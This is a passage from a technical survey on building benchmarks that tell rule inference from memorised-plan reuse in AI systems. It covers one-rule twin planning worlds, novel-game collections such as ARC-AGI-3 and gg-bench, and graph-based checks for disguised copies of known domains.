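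The check for other unsolvable instances has to explore every reachable state, because a planner that runs out of time has not shown that no plan exists. Rintanen's exhaustive planner took up to about two minutes on instances with 20 facts and was too slow for larger ones. If the designer instead discards every instance that a planner cannot solve quickly, the test will contain only problems that suit that planner. When goals are set by random actions, the designer already knows that a plan exists and can keep the hard instances.

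Actions that the solution does not need can serve as distractors, which a system that plans should be able to ignore. The designer should decide how many to include, because otherwise a file with twelve actions may describe a world in which only two matter. The printed Reasoning Core example would have failed the shuffling test, since its two steps work in either order.

The generator and the scoring program can also contain mistakes. Sileo and colleagues audited two other collections of generated reasoning problems, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, and confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full credit to any non-empty answer. One SynLogic generator could print constraints that contradicted its own stored solution. The audit was neither independent nor blinded, and Sileo and colleagues had repeatedly corrected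 their own collection, so they do not treat the results as a ranking. The results do show that such defects can go unnoticed in published, widely used collections.

One easily copied part of their method was to give a fairly small language model the easiest problems from each generator and investigate every answer that did not get full marks, because a failure on a very easy problem often points to a bug. This method cannot detect a scorer that gives too many marks, so someone also has to read the code or submit wrong answers on purpose. Khandelwal and colleagues tested the PDDLFuse validator on 20 optimal plans in each of eight domains, and it accepted all of them. But a validator that accepted everything would have passed too, so the test should have included invalid plans.

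### A worked example and its one-rule twin

A small domain can pass all these filters. It has four facts, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | q | p |
| B | q | p, r | q |
| C | q, r | s | r |

Only *p* holds at the start, and the goal is to have both *r* and *s*. A solver can work backwards. Only C produces *s*, but C deletes *r*, so B must come after C to restore it. C itself needs *q* and *r* together. B produces *r* but deletes *q*, so A has to come between B and C to restore *q*. The first B also needs *q*, which A can supply from the start. The plan is therefore A B A C B, and the facts change as follows:

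{p} → A → {q} → B → {p, r} → A → {q, r} → C → {q, s} → B → {p, r, s}

This is the shortest plan. Only one action is legal at each of the first three steps. At {q, r}, the solver can choose B, which leads back to {p, r}, or C, after which only B is legal. Removing any of the three actions would make the instance unsolvable. The solver has to give up *r*, a goal it has already reached, to get *s*.

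Now change one rule, so that C needs *p* and *r* instead of *q* and *r*. The old plan fails at its fourth step, because the facts are then {q, r} and C needs *p*. But B produces *p* and *r* together, so C can now follow B immediately. The solver then uses A and B again to restore *r*. The new plan is A B C A B:

{p} → A → {q} → B → {p, r} → C → {p, s} → A → {q, s} → B → {p, r, s}

The two worlds are one-rule twins, meaning they have the same names, start, goal and effects but differ in a single precondition. Their shortest plans have the same length and use each action the same number of times. Yet no plan of any length works in both worlds, because exactly one of *p* and *q* holds at any time, so the first use of C in a plan is legal in one world and illegal in the other.

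Twins distinguish inference from reuse because they share almost everything that could lead a system to retrieve a stored plan. A system that retrieves a plan based on names, the goal or the general look of the problem will give the same answer to both twins, and at least one answer will be wrong. To solve both, it has to take account of the changed precondition. Limited memory should affect the twins about equally, since their plans are equally long and involve the same number of facts. If a system usually solves one twin but not the other, poor memory is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

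The comparison provides little evidence about retrieval unless the system has a plan to reuse, and it may have none if both twins are random worlds it has never seen. The designer can base one twin on a familiar domain, as in the altered Blocksworld where a block put on the table is no longer clear, or show the system one twin with its solution and ask it to solve the other. The second option would need only a small change to PlanBench prompts, which already contain a solved instance.

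A program can look for twins by changing a rule, solving the new instance, and checking that the old plan fails. Most changes do not produce a twin. In the *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world, for example, there are ten ways to replace one precondition of an action with another fact. Nine make the instance unsolvable, and the tenth gives the twin above.

This pair is also too small for a real test. A solver that picks legal actions at random reaches the goal in five steps half the time in each world, so it solves both a quarter of the time. The two plans differ only in the order of their third and fourth steps, so a system that swaps those steps by mistake could appear to be reusing the other world's plan. In larger worlds, the designer can choose twins whose plans differ in more places. If the system's wrong answers are then usually the other twin's plan, rather than a variety of mistakes, it is probably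 reusing that plan.

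## Building games and text worlds whose rules must be discovered

The *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world would test whether an agent can discover rules if the designer hid the table of actions and gave the agent only three buttons and a list of the facts that currently hold. It would be a poor test, though, because if pressing the button for an illegal action does nothing, an agent that presses buttons at random reaches the goal after 18 presses on average without learning anything. A world with hidden rules has to be large or dangerous enough that random trial and error fails. The designer also has to decide what the agent sees, whether it knows the goal, and whether it can undo a mistake. Names and pictures need particular care, because an agent that can guess the rules from them doesn't have to discover them.

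### What a novel game should require

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose using novel games to test how quickly a system can build a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the objects, rules and causal relations in an environment. They write that many existing tests of generalization, such as Procgen, vary only the appearance or the starting conditions. A novel game, they say, must have a new structure. Some of its rules, objects or goals should be hidden so that the player has to experiment, and it should differ enough from chess, Go and the classic Atari games that neither an old world model nor an online walkthrough would help. The rules may also change during play.

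They also require that ordinary people find each game intuitive and can learn it, and that the collection be diverse. Some games should depend on space or physics and others on what another player wants or believes. Some should give no instructions, while others offer a tutorial or a demonstration.

It is hard to make a game both intuitive to people and novel to a language model. People find a game intuitive when it fits what they already expect of objects, gravity or other players, and a language model has read a great deal about all of these. In an arbitrary world, the model could rely less on what it has read, but people might fail too, and then the model's failure would be hard to interpret. Human players are also useful for showing that the rules can be worked out, though Ying, Collins and colleagues do not stress this. Only a player who doesn't know the rules can show it, since a solver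 that is given them shows just that the goal is reachable.

Novelty also wears off as systems gain experience with a game. Ying, Collins and colleagues therefore think of a benchmark as a process that keeps producing games. Designers can write each game from scratch, which gives them the most control but takes a lot of work, or they can change the rules, objectives or number of players in an existing game. Ying and colleagues recommend changing existing games, partly because people already know the originals. Familiarity with the original also provides the old plan needed for tests that use pairs of games that differ by one rule.

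### ARC-AGI-3: a hand-made collection

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced original turn-based games, "each handcrafted by a team of human game designers", without instructions or stated goals. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), explains how the team built them. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours. Each game allows some or all of five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between the player's turns, although one action can set off a short animation. Slow reactions and difficult controls are therefore unlikely to explain a low score.

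A language model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to find out what winning means. The foundation wants to test exploring, modelling the environment, setting goals, and planning together. This combination is realistic, but it makes failures hard to interpret, because a model that worked out every rule and then pursued the wrong target could get the same score as one that understood nothing.

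Designers may expect players to have only very basic knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as a key or a flower, or conventions such as green for "go". Each environment has a four-character code instead of its working title, which might reveal the goal.

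The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that a random player sometimes finishes it. It replaces instructions by showing the player what the controls do and what finishing a level looks like. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Every environment has several mechanics, and the designers consider it a mistake to use a single mechanic that only grows in size. This makes it harder for a system to succeed with one method learned on the first level, which is possible in Blocksworld. The design rules call for at least six levels per environment, although the scoring section assumes five.

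An environment passed through four stages of production:

1. Specification: a developer wrote a description of the concept, and the team reviewed it before anyone wrote code.
2. Internal: the developer built a prototype and tested it with colleagues.
3. External: ten members of the public tried it. The foundation considered an environment only if at least two of them completed every level at their first encounter with it.
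4. Done: the environment was ready to go into one of the three sets.

Programs checked for easy wins and bugs throughout. Random players took up to 50,000 steps to see whether they could beat a level by accident, and up to a million steps to confirm that every level after the tutorial stayed unbeaten. Another program built a graph of the states a player can reach and estimated how often random play would win. The limit for each level was one random win in 10,000 attempts. In one published example, a random player wins the first level once in 355 attempts, so the foundation evidently does not apply this limit to tutorials. The developers also checked for environments that were too similar to one another.

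The finished collection has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation reversed the balance because it believes frontier models had trained on many puzzles resembling the older tests. It also made the public environments easier and gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the private ones, so practising on them should help less with the private ones.

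The private environments must stay secret because their levels vary too little to stop memorized solutions from working. The foundation released a program that gets full marks on every public environment by replaying recordings of human players, and a system that recalled whole plans would do just as well. If a private environment leaked, a designer would have to write a replacement, which is slow. People tested 414 candidate environments, about three times as many as the final 135, and the foundation found that thinking of new ideas was often harder than implementing them.

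### Games that language models write or adapt

*gg-bench* uses a language model instead of human designers to create its games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player strategy games. The same model then turned each rulebook into a program and described what each numbered move means. Generating the games cost $1,162.

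Because nobody had ever played these two-player games, Verma and colleagues trained agents to serve as opponents. They used self-play, in which an agent plays against earlier versions of itself. Each agent trained for a million steps, starting with random moves and making fewer of them as training went on. During the test, the agent chooses each move by simulating 100 continuations of the game and favoring moves that often lead to a win.

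Only 126 of the 1,000 games survived four filters:

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Keyword | Games with an exponentially large set of moves, such as many word games |
| Execution | Programs that crash, including after a move they list as legal |
| Timeout | Games that exceed 100 moves or 1.5 hours in a trial with a small language model, or that raise errors more than 20% of the time |
| Skill | Games in which no trained agent beats another more than 80% of the time |

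To filter for games that reward skill, Verma and colleagues saved the agent at four points in training and compared every pair of versions. In the pair with the most one-sided result, the loser became the opponent for language models, and the winner showed that a better player exists. The idea is sensible, but the sample seems too small. If each pair played six matches, as the description suggests, a score of five to one was enough to pass. In a game of pure luck, one player wins at least five of six matches 22% of the time. With six pairs, such a game would pass about 77% of the time. Some of the surviving games may therefore reward skill much less than the filter implies.

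The filters also narrowed the range of games. Number games made up 20.3% of the original 1,000 and 36.7% of those that passed, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are easier to program. A typical game that passed is Prime Claim, in which players take turns claiming the integers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its own value to the player's score, but a composite number also gives points to the opponent. The rulebooks are new, since o1 wrote them all for this collection, but the mechanics can be familiar, as in a combat game that works like rock-paper-scissors with spells.

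Verma and colleagues checked ten of the surviving games by hand and found that all ten programs followed their rulebooks. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if a quarter of the games were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty ones about one time in twenty.

Unlike ARC-AGI-3, *gg-bench* gives the language model a rulebook. The model also receives a list of legal moves at every turn. A tester could withhold the rulebook without changing the programs, but players would then need many matches to learn what counts as a win.

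In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from games that people already enjoy. They sampled 7,500 games from the Apple App Store and Steam and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then scored these for suitability. A game had to be playable within a few minutes, have a measurable score, run in a web browser and need little specialist knowledge, which ruled out poker. This left 100 games.

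Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automated tests caught bugs, and then a person played the result and told the model what to fix, over an average of 4.7 rounds. The process took about 30 minutes per game. The researchers released 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

Adapting existing games is an easy way to cover a wide range of skills, but the adapted games are not very new. Viewers who compared clips rated the mechanics of an adaptation 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to its source, against 16.8 for an unrelated game. Ying, Truong and colleagues consider this a success because they wanted to preserve the original play. The similarity is a weakness when testing whether a model relies on retrieval, because a popular game probably has reviews and guides online, and a model that has read them may know the strategy even though the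 code is new. The models also receive a description of each game. Players can propose new mechanics through the same interface, and a variant made this way would better test whether a model can abandon the usual strategy.

### AutumnBench: exploration before the question

In the games above, a player learns the rules while trying to win. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two activities. Its benchmark, *AutumnBench*, has 43 grid worlds, mostly 16×16 cells, with at most five types of object. In one, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same state can have different results.

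The agent first explores without a goal or a score. It can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world, and it decides when to stop. It knows what type of question will follow but not the details. There are three types, which gives 129 problems:

- Prediction: the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
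- Change detection: one rule changes partway through a new session, and the agent has to report the earliest moment at which it changed.
- Planning: the agent receives a target arrangement for part of the grid and has to produce it, without being able to reset.

An agent cannot pass by finding one sequence of actions that earns points, because nothing earns points while it explores. It can also reset the world without penalty, so an experiment cannot ruin the world permanently, as one could in the altered Blocksworld. The three question types help locate failures. If an agent predicts well but plans badly in the same world, it probably learned the rules but could not use them to plan. If it does both badly, it may never have learned them. Guessing is a bigger problem for prediction than for planning, since a random choice among six options is right 17% of the time.

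Warrier and colleagues programmed the worlds in Autumn, a language for describing cause and effect on grids. They write that the worlds meet the three requirements for novel games, but two of them helped write those requirements, so this is partly a self-assessment. The collection includes Atari-like games and the old strategy game Nim, and an agent that recognised Nim could skip most of the exploration.

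The four collections differ in how far a program can replace a human author:

| Collection | Source of the rules | Worlds | What the player learns in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Human designers | 135 | That it is a game to win |
| gg-bench | A language model | 126 | All the rules and the legal moves |
| AI GameStore | Popular games, which a model rewrites with human help | 100 | A description of the game |
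| AutumnBench | Researchers | 43 | The type of question to expect |

Only gg-bench can produce new games without human involvement. Each game that survives filtering costs about $9, excluding the cost of training opponents. ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench are newly authored rather than procedurally generated, and AI GameStore falls between the two. Human authors can build in a tutorial or a misleading first impression, but they produce few worlds. An automatic pipeline can produce many, but they tend to be games that a model readily generates and a program can easily check.

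### TextWorld and the common-sense problem

Text adventures are an older way to make worlds for an agent to explore. The player reads a description of a room, types a command such as "open mailbox", and reads what happens. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a Microsoft system for training reinforcement learning agents, generates such games from a set of logical rules.

Its rules closely resemble STRIPS actions. To take an apple from a fridge, for example, the player must be in the same room as the fridge, the fridge must be open and the apple must be in it. The action deletes the fact that the apple is in the fridge and adds the fact that the player is carrying the apple.

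The generator first lays out rooms by a random walk and scatters objects among them. It then looks for a quest, a sequence of actions where each produces something the next one needs, and rejects sequences that return to an earlier state. The facts that the last action produces become the goal. The generator can also work backwards and create objects as it needs them. To make a quest that ends with eating an apple, it puts the player in a kitchen with an apple in hand, then creates a fridge, moves the apple into it and closes the door. The game starts from that state, and the solution is to open the fridge, take the apple and eat it. Finally, templates turn the facts into English. The instructions can list every step, name only the last one, or leave the player to find the goal.

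TextWorld is fully procedural, but almost all its variety is on rung 1, in new rooms, objects and quests. *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022) counts only three kinds of goal in TextWorld: cooking a meal, collecting coins and finding treasure. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game tests for language models, made TextWorld games harder by changing the number of rooms and adding obstacles and irrelevant rooms. The quests are also the kind of chain that a simple template covers.

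An agent that understands English can infer most of the rules from the words instead of having to discover them. Côté and colleagues built common sense into the system so that people could understand the games. Keys open locks, containers hold things, and the player can eat food. Colors provide extra hints, since a red key always opens a red chest. This was reasonable in 2018, when the agents were learning language from scratch and researchers regarded common sense as part of the challenge. A large language model already has that common sense, so if it unlocks the chest on its first attempt, it may have learned nothing from the game.

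TextWorld has a plainer vocabulary that replaces most names with a type and a number, but this removes only some of the hints that names give about the rules. In the published example, the objects include "snack6", a "C-key" and a "C-box", and the player can still type "take" and "eat". A model that knows what keys and snacks are for can guess the rules as easily as it could with the original names.

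### Inverted and invented rules

One remedy is to keep familiar words but make them misleading. *Mars* (2024) does this in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new landscape for every episode. *Mars* alters the terrain, what keeps the player alive and which tasks depend on which others, while keeping the tasks possible. *AutoEnv* (2025), a collection of 36 automatically created environments, includes eight with inverted meanings, where poison restores health and water reduces it. The other 28 follow common sense, so a tester can compare the two groups.

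*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text-game templates written by hand, some with deliberately counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work does not. The agent knows its goal and the available actions but not the rules, and it plays five or ten episodes of each game. In half of the games every episode is the same, while in the other half the characters, objects or layout change but the core rule does not. These changes show whether an agent has learned that stealing from colleagues works or only remembers which colleague to target. A person has to invent each new rule, although a program can vary the existing templates.

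Inverting familiar rules makes an agent's mistakes easy to interpret. An agent that keeps drinking water while its health falls is clearly relying on what it knew before. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) makes the same argument about altered laws of physics, where a model that still applies the real laws provides direct evidence about how it reasons. But a simple inversion can be too easy to guess. Once the agent learns that poison heals, it may infer that water harms without trying it, and then do well by reversing common sense. A designer can prevent this by inverting only some of the rules.

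The alternative is to invent rules that common sense neither supports nor contradicts. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the agent experiments on simulated bodies that obey laws very different from those in textbooks, then describes those laws in words and in code. The code shows whether the agent can predict what will happen, which is useful because nothing else in the test requires planning.

For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 text worlds with invented rules to study how agents pass on what they learn. The names are random made-up words, and a list of banned words keeps terms that would reveal the rules off the screen. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the player has made one further move.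 If the player does not complete it correctly within three moves, everything stops. The player wins by completing the operation four times. The rules are hidden, so the player sees only the lamps, the controls and a row of five marks that records progress.

Each world has 16 instances with the same rules but different layouts, starting values and solutions. Replaying the solution of one instance in another succeeds at most 5% of the time. This is the protection that fixed levels lack, because an agent gains little by remembering a route and a great deal by learning a rule. Liu drafted 60 worlds with the help of a coding agent, combining three to five mechanisms in each, and put them through a series of checks:

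- A solver that knows the rules must reach the goal in every instance, using 55–70% of the available moves.
- In 2,000 games of random play, no more than two may reach the goal.
- A language model that reads a summary of the rules, at most 300 characters long, must win at least eight games out of ten.
- The same model without the summary must win no more than two out of ten.

Four worlds failed and Liu dropped them.

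The last two checks are easy to copy, and they help locate the cause of a model's failure, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves open. If a model wins when it knows the rules but loses when it doesn't, its difficulty lies in discovering them, not in reading the screen or carrying out a plan. This comparison depends on a well-worded summary of the rules. Several of Liu's summaries stated every rule but still failed the check until Liu reworded them.

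## Checking that a new world is not an old one in disguise

A domain with random names and newly generated instances can still have the same underlying rules as Blocksworld. A designer therefore has to ask in what sense the world is new to the system under test before interpreting a result.

### Three claims about novelty

People may call a world new because its text is absent from the training data, because its structure is absent, or because it lies outside the range of worlds the system trained on. These claims need different evidence. A designer can support the claim about text by generating the world after the model's training data ends, or by keeping it private. The claim about structure is stronger, since Blocksworld with random names has new text but old rules. The claim about range is stronger still. If the same generator supplied a million training problems, a randomly sampled domain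 can have rules that nobody has ever written down and still be very similar to many worlds the system has practised on.

| World | New text? | New structure? | Outside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Blocksworld instance | No | No | No |
| Blocksworld with fresh random names | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh domain from a generator that supplied training problems | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
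| Fresh domain from a generator built on other principles | Yes | Probably | Possibly |

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they cannot confirm directly that a structure is missing from it. They can instead compare the new world with a library of known domains, such as those from planning competitions, classic puzzles and the published output of domain generators. A match proves that the world is old, but a world that matches nothing in the library may still be in the training data.

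### Comparing the rules

The simplest way to check whether two domains differ only in their names is to try every renaming. The *p*-*q*-*r*-*s* world has four facts and three actions, so it has 4! × 3! = 144 renamings. This number grows very quickly with the size of the world, so a designer needs a faster method.

The usual check is to turn the rules into a coloured graph. Each fact and each action becomes a node, and lines of three colours show which facts an action needs, adds and deletes. The program then discards the names. Two sets of rules are the same apart from names if their graphs are isomorphic, meaning that the nodes of one can be paired with those of the other so that every line has a counterpart of the same colour. Software can also give each graph a canonical labelling, a standard numbering that is the same whatever the original names were. The designer can store these labellings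 and compare each new world's labelling with them.

The one-rule twins pass this check because no renaming of actions and facts turns one world into the other. In both worlds, B is the only action that adds two facts and C is the only one that requires two, so each action must correspond to the action with the same name. A's precondition is *p* in both worlds, so *p* must also correspond to *p*. But C requires *q* in one world and *p* in the other.

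*Graph-Based Domain Mapping for Transfer Learning in General Games* (Kuhlmann and Stone, 2007) develops a version of this method for general game playing, a competition in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games. The organisers scrambled the names, so a program could not tell from the words whether it had played a game before. The paper sketches a proof that two of its graphs are isomorphic exactly when the games differ only in names and rule order. Checking a new game against about 100 old ones, including many variants of each, never took more than 27 seconds. *IPC* (2019) describes a similar graph for PDDL, with a node for every part of a planning task and an arrow from each part to its components.

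The comparison could be slow in theory, since Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024) proved in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* that matching two planning instances is as hard as matching graphs in general, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. In practice, the comparison rules out most non-matching pairs early. Two people may also describe the same goal with different sets of facts, so *Planetarium* (2024), a test of how well language models translate text into PDDL, fills in the facts that a goal implies before it compares two problems, using a separate procedure for each of its three domains.

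This method misses any disguise that changes how the rules are written as well as the names. Zhang, Liu and Li, in *Space-Consistent Game Equivalence Detection in General Game Playing*, give several examples, such as numbering the cells of a board from 1 to 9 instead of by row and column. They also cite Number Scrabble, in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a square:

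| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Number Scrabble is therefore tic-tac-toe with rules about sums instead of lines.

### Comparing the reachable states

A state graph has a node for every state the world can reach and an arrow for every legal action, so it captures what the rules do regardless of how they are written. If two instances have the same state graph, with the start and the goals in corresponding places, any plan for one translates into a plan for the other. The graph also contains nearly all the information about the dynamics. The program in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (2019) produced a PDDL-like domain from only the labelled state graph of one small instance, with no list of objects or facts. The experiments covered Blocksworld, Towers of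 Hanoi, Gripper and a grid world.

Ferry and Gripper show what this comparison can find. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between ports, one at a time. In Gripper, a robot carries balls between rooms. Give the robot a single hand, and the two worlds correspond as follows:

| Ferry | Gripper with one hand |
|---|---|
| The ferry is at a port | The robot is in a room |
| A car is at a port | A ball is in a room |
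| A car is on the ferry | The hand holds a ball |
| The ferry is empty | The hand is free |
| Sail | Move |
| Board | Pick up |
| Debark | Drop |

With two ports and two cars, there are four ways to place the cars if both are ashore. If one is on board, it can be either car, and the other can be at either port, which makes four more. The ferry can be at either port in each of these eight arrangements, so there are 16 states. Two rooms and two balls also give 16 states.

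The states also connect in the same way. Fourteen of them form a ring, and the other two are dead ends attached to it, in which the ferry is at one port and both cars are at the other. If the ferry and both cars start at the first port and the cars have to reach the second, the shortest plan is board, sail, debark, sail, board, sail, debark. These seven steps go halfway around the ring, and taking the other car first goes around the other side. The shortest Gripper plan is pick up, move, drop, move, pick up, move, drop.

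Comparing the domain files doesn't reveal this match. In the versions that Murray and colleagues print, the Gripper actions for picking up and dropping a ball include a particular hand, which has no counterpart in Ferry. The state graphs also differ, because Ferry allows sailing only between different ports, while Gripper lets a robot "move" from a room to the same room. These moves add 16 arrows that lead back to where they began. A strict comparison of the graphs would reject the match because of these useless actions, so the designer should delete them first.

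The match holds for any number of items, but not for the usual form of Gripper. In lecture slides by Helmert, the robot has a left and a right arm. With two balls, this version has 28 states, and the shortest plan has five steps because the robot can carry both balls at once. A small instance can also hide a difference between domains. A ferry with room for two cars has the same state graph as an ordinary ferry when there is only one car, but with two cars it has 18 states instead of 16. A designer should therefore compare instances of several sizes, though matches at those sizes do not prove that the whole domains match.

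The computation required rises quickly with problem size. Ferry with two ports has 12,288 states for ten cars and about 23 million for twenty. Merging states that differ only in which car is which can reduce the count. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (2024) encodes states as coloured graphs to test whether they are equivalent. If all twenty cars have the same destination, merging leaves just 82 states. If each car has its own destination, the cars are not interchangeable, so merging does not reduce the count.

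For many pairs, a designer can avoid the full comparison by counting each world's reachable states. The one-rule twins, for instance, have seven and eight, so their graphs cannot match.

### Looser matches

Old plans can still work after a world's rules change, even if its state graph changes too. The simplest such change is to add a redundant fact, such as "hand busy" in Blocksworld, which is true whenever the hand holds a block. This changes the coloured graph of the rules but leaves the states in one-to-one correspondence with the originals. Adding a bundled action, which planning researchers call a macro, also changes the state graph. For example, an action that picks up a block and stacks it in one go creates shortcuts between states, but every old plan still works.

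*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a program that can recognise two domains as equivalent even when one combines several actions into one. It counts domains as equivalent if the same problems can be solved in both, even by different plans. For each action, a planner searches for a sequence of other actions with the same effect, and if it finds one, the program removes the action. A second program then looks for a way to match the facts of the two domains. Shrinah and colleagues tested D-VAL on 75 pairs of domains, each consisting of a competition domain and an edited copy, and it produced its results in under 43 seconds. For four domains in which different actions have the same effects, it could confirm equivalence but could not rule it out.

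Editing a domain's rules does not always produce a new domain. Shrinah and colleagues deleted an action from the Hiking domain in which someone drives a passenger and a tent to a new place. They expected this to change what the domain could do, but three other driving actions in sequence had the same result. Swapping two arguments in another Hiking action also changed nothing important, because the two people it referred to had the same role. A generator that adds, removes or edits rules at random will sometimes make changes like these, so a change in the domain file is only weak evidence that the world works differently.

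D-VAL also matched Mystery, an old disguised domain, to the transport domain it disguises, after Shrinah and colleagues had edited both by hand. In Mystery, loading is called "overcome", moving is "feast" and unloading is "succumb". Mystery Blocksworld uses the same three words for stacking, unstacking and putting down. A designer who reuses these words may give the model a clue that the planning problem is a disguised one.

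The program requires both domains to have the same number of predicates, the basic types of fact. It would therefore fail to recognize Blocksworld with the added "hand busy" predicate, although comparing state graphs shows the match at once. It would also miss the match between Ferry and one-handed Gripper, because it pairs only predicates with the same number of arguments. "The ferry is empty" has no arguments, and every fact in Gripper refers to at least one object.

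Two other kinds of match matter because plans carry over in only one direction. In one, the new world contains an old one. For example, if a designer adds a few distractor actions to Blocksworld, every Blocksworld plan still works, even though the two worlds' rules and states don't match. Lequen and colleagues show that finding an old instance inside a larger one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Their program first rules out impossible pairings and then passes the rest to a general-purpose logic solver.

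A new world may also be a simplification of an old one. Lequen and colleagues use Rubik's cubes as an example. The 2×2×2 cube behaves like the corners of the ordinary 3×3×3 cube, so someone who knows a sequence of turns that solves the large cube can use it, without a new plan, to solve a small cube with the same arrangement of corners. A comparison of state graphs would miss this relationship, because the large cube has more than 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations and the small one has about three million.

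Jung and Hoey's *Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing* estimates how close two games are by approximating a distance between the graphs of their rules. Kuhlmann and Stone instead generated common variants of each known game, such as one with a larger board or a reversed goal, and checked whether a new game exactly matched any of them. Their method had trouble when many rules changed at once, as they do between three-player and four-player Chinese checkers.

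However, the distance between two worlds is a poor guide to whether a plan stored from one will work in the other. The one-rule twins have no plan in common, although they differ by only one precondition, and the two cubes share plans despite being very different. When a comparison shows a near match, the designer should translate some of the old plans and run them through the validator.

### ARC-AGI-3's compression test

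The developers of *ARC-AGI-3* needed to compare games with no shared rule notation, so they compared the programs that solve them. They considered two environments too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. In symbols, if the separate programs have lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂ and the joint program has length *L*₁₂, the pair fails when

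*L*₁₂ ≤ ½(*L*₁ + *L*₂).

The idea is sensible, because a shared method should have to appear only once in the joint program. But the threshold is more lenient than it looks. Suppose each solution has 900 lines of shared method and 100 lines of its own. The joint program then has 900 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 lines, which is over the limit of 1,000, so two games whose solutions share 90% of their lines count as distinct. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, so if every program is as short as possible, the pair fails only when a single program solves both games without any additions. Real programs are longer than necessary, so the result depends partly on how hard someone tried to shorten the joint one.

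Whether two games pass as distinct also depends on what counts as a solution. If replaying a recorded list of moves is enough, two copies of the same game with different layouts need separate recordings and will probably pass. If a program may try every reachable state until it wins, that one program solves any small game, and almost every pair fails. A reasonable rule would fall between these, for example requiring a solution to work on new layouts within a limited number of moves. The technical paper specifies neither the kind of solver nor the programming language.

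The choice of language matters because it determines which ideas a program can use without defining them. Suppose one game is about rotating shapes and another is about reflecting them. If the language has a command that tries every symmetry, the same short program might solve both, but without that command each game needs its own code. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them, but a solution to a small game could easily be shorter than the translator.

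The test would also take considerable work, because the 135 finished environments form 9,045 pairs and each pair would need its own joint program. And it compares games only with each other, so it can't show whether two quite distinct environments both resemble games that a model already knows.

### Evidence that models recognise disguised worlds

Giving everything in a world a random name leaves the structure of its rules unchanged. In Blocksworld, the action of picking up a block has three preconditions, one add effect and three delete effects, whatever it is called. Putting a block down has one precondition, three add effects and one delete effect. A system that has seen many copies of Blocksworld might recognise it from these patterns.

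Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in eight planning domains with random strings, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still recognized four of them from their structure. In its written reasoning, the model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It described Sokoban, for example, as a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

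Recognition doesn't seem to have made much difference to the results, since after obfuscation the model solved a net seven fewer tasks in the domains it named and a net seven fewer in those it didn't. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is more than recall of known domains. This seems right for whole domains, but a model can use a familiar template without naming the problem it came from. Its failure to mention Spanner is therefore weaker evidence that it didn't recognize the domain than its mention of "Sokoban" is that it did. The method also requires access to the model's reasoning. A designer can supplement it by asking the system, after the test, which known problem the domain most resembles.

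The ARC Prize Foundation reports a similar case from an earlier kind of test. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think such puzzles as arrays of numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which both match ARC's colour code. If ten colours were assigned to ten numbers at random, a guesser would get both right one time in 90.

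The foundation infers that ARC data is well represented in the model's training. That is a fair conclusion about the format, but a model could have learned the colour code from public ARC puzzles without having seen anything like the puzzle it was solving.

### Training on a generator's whole range

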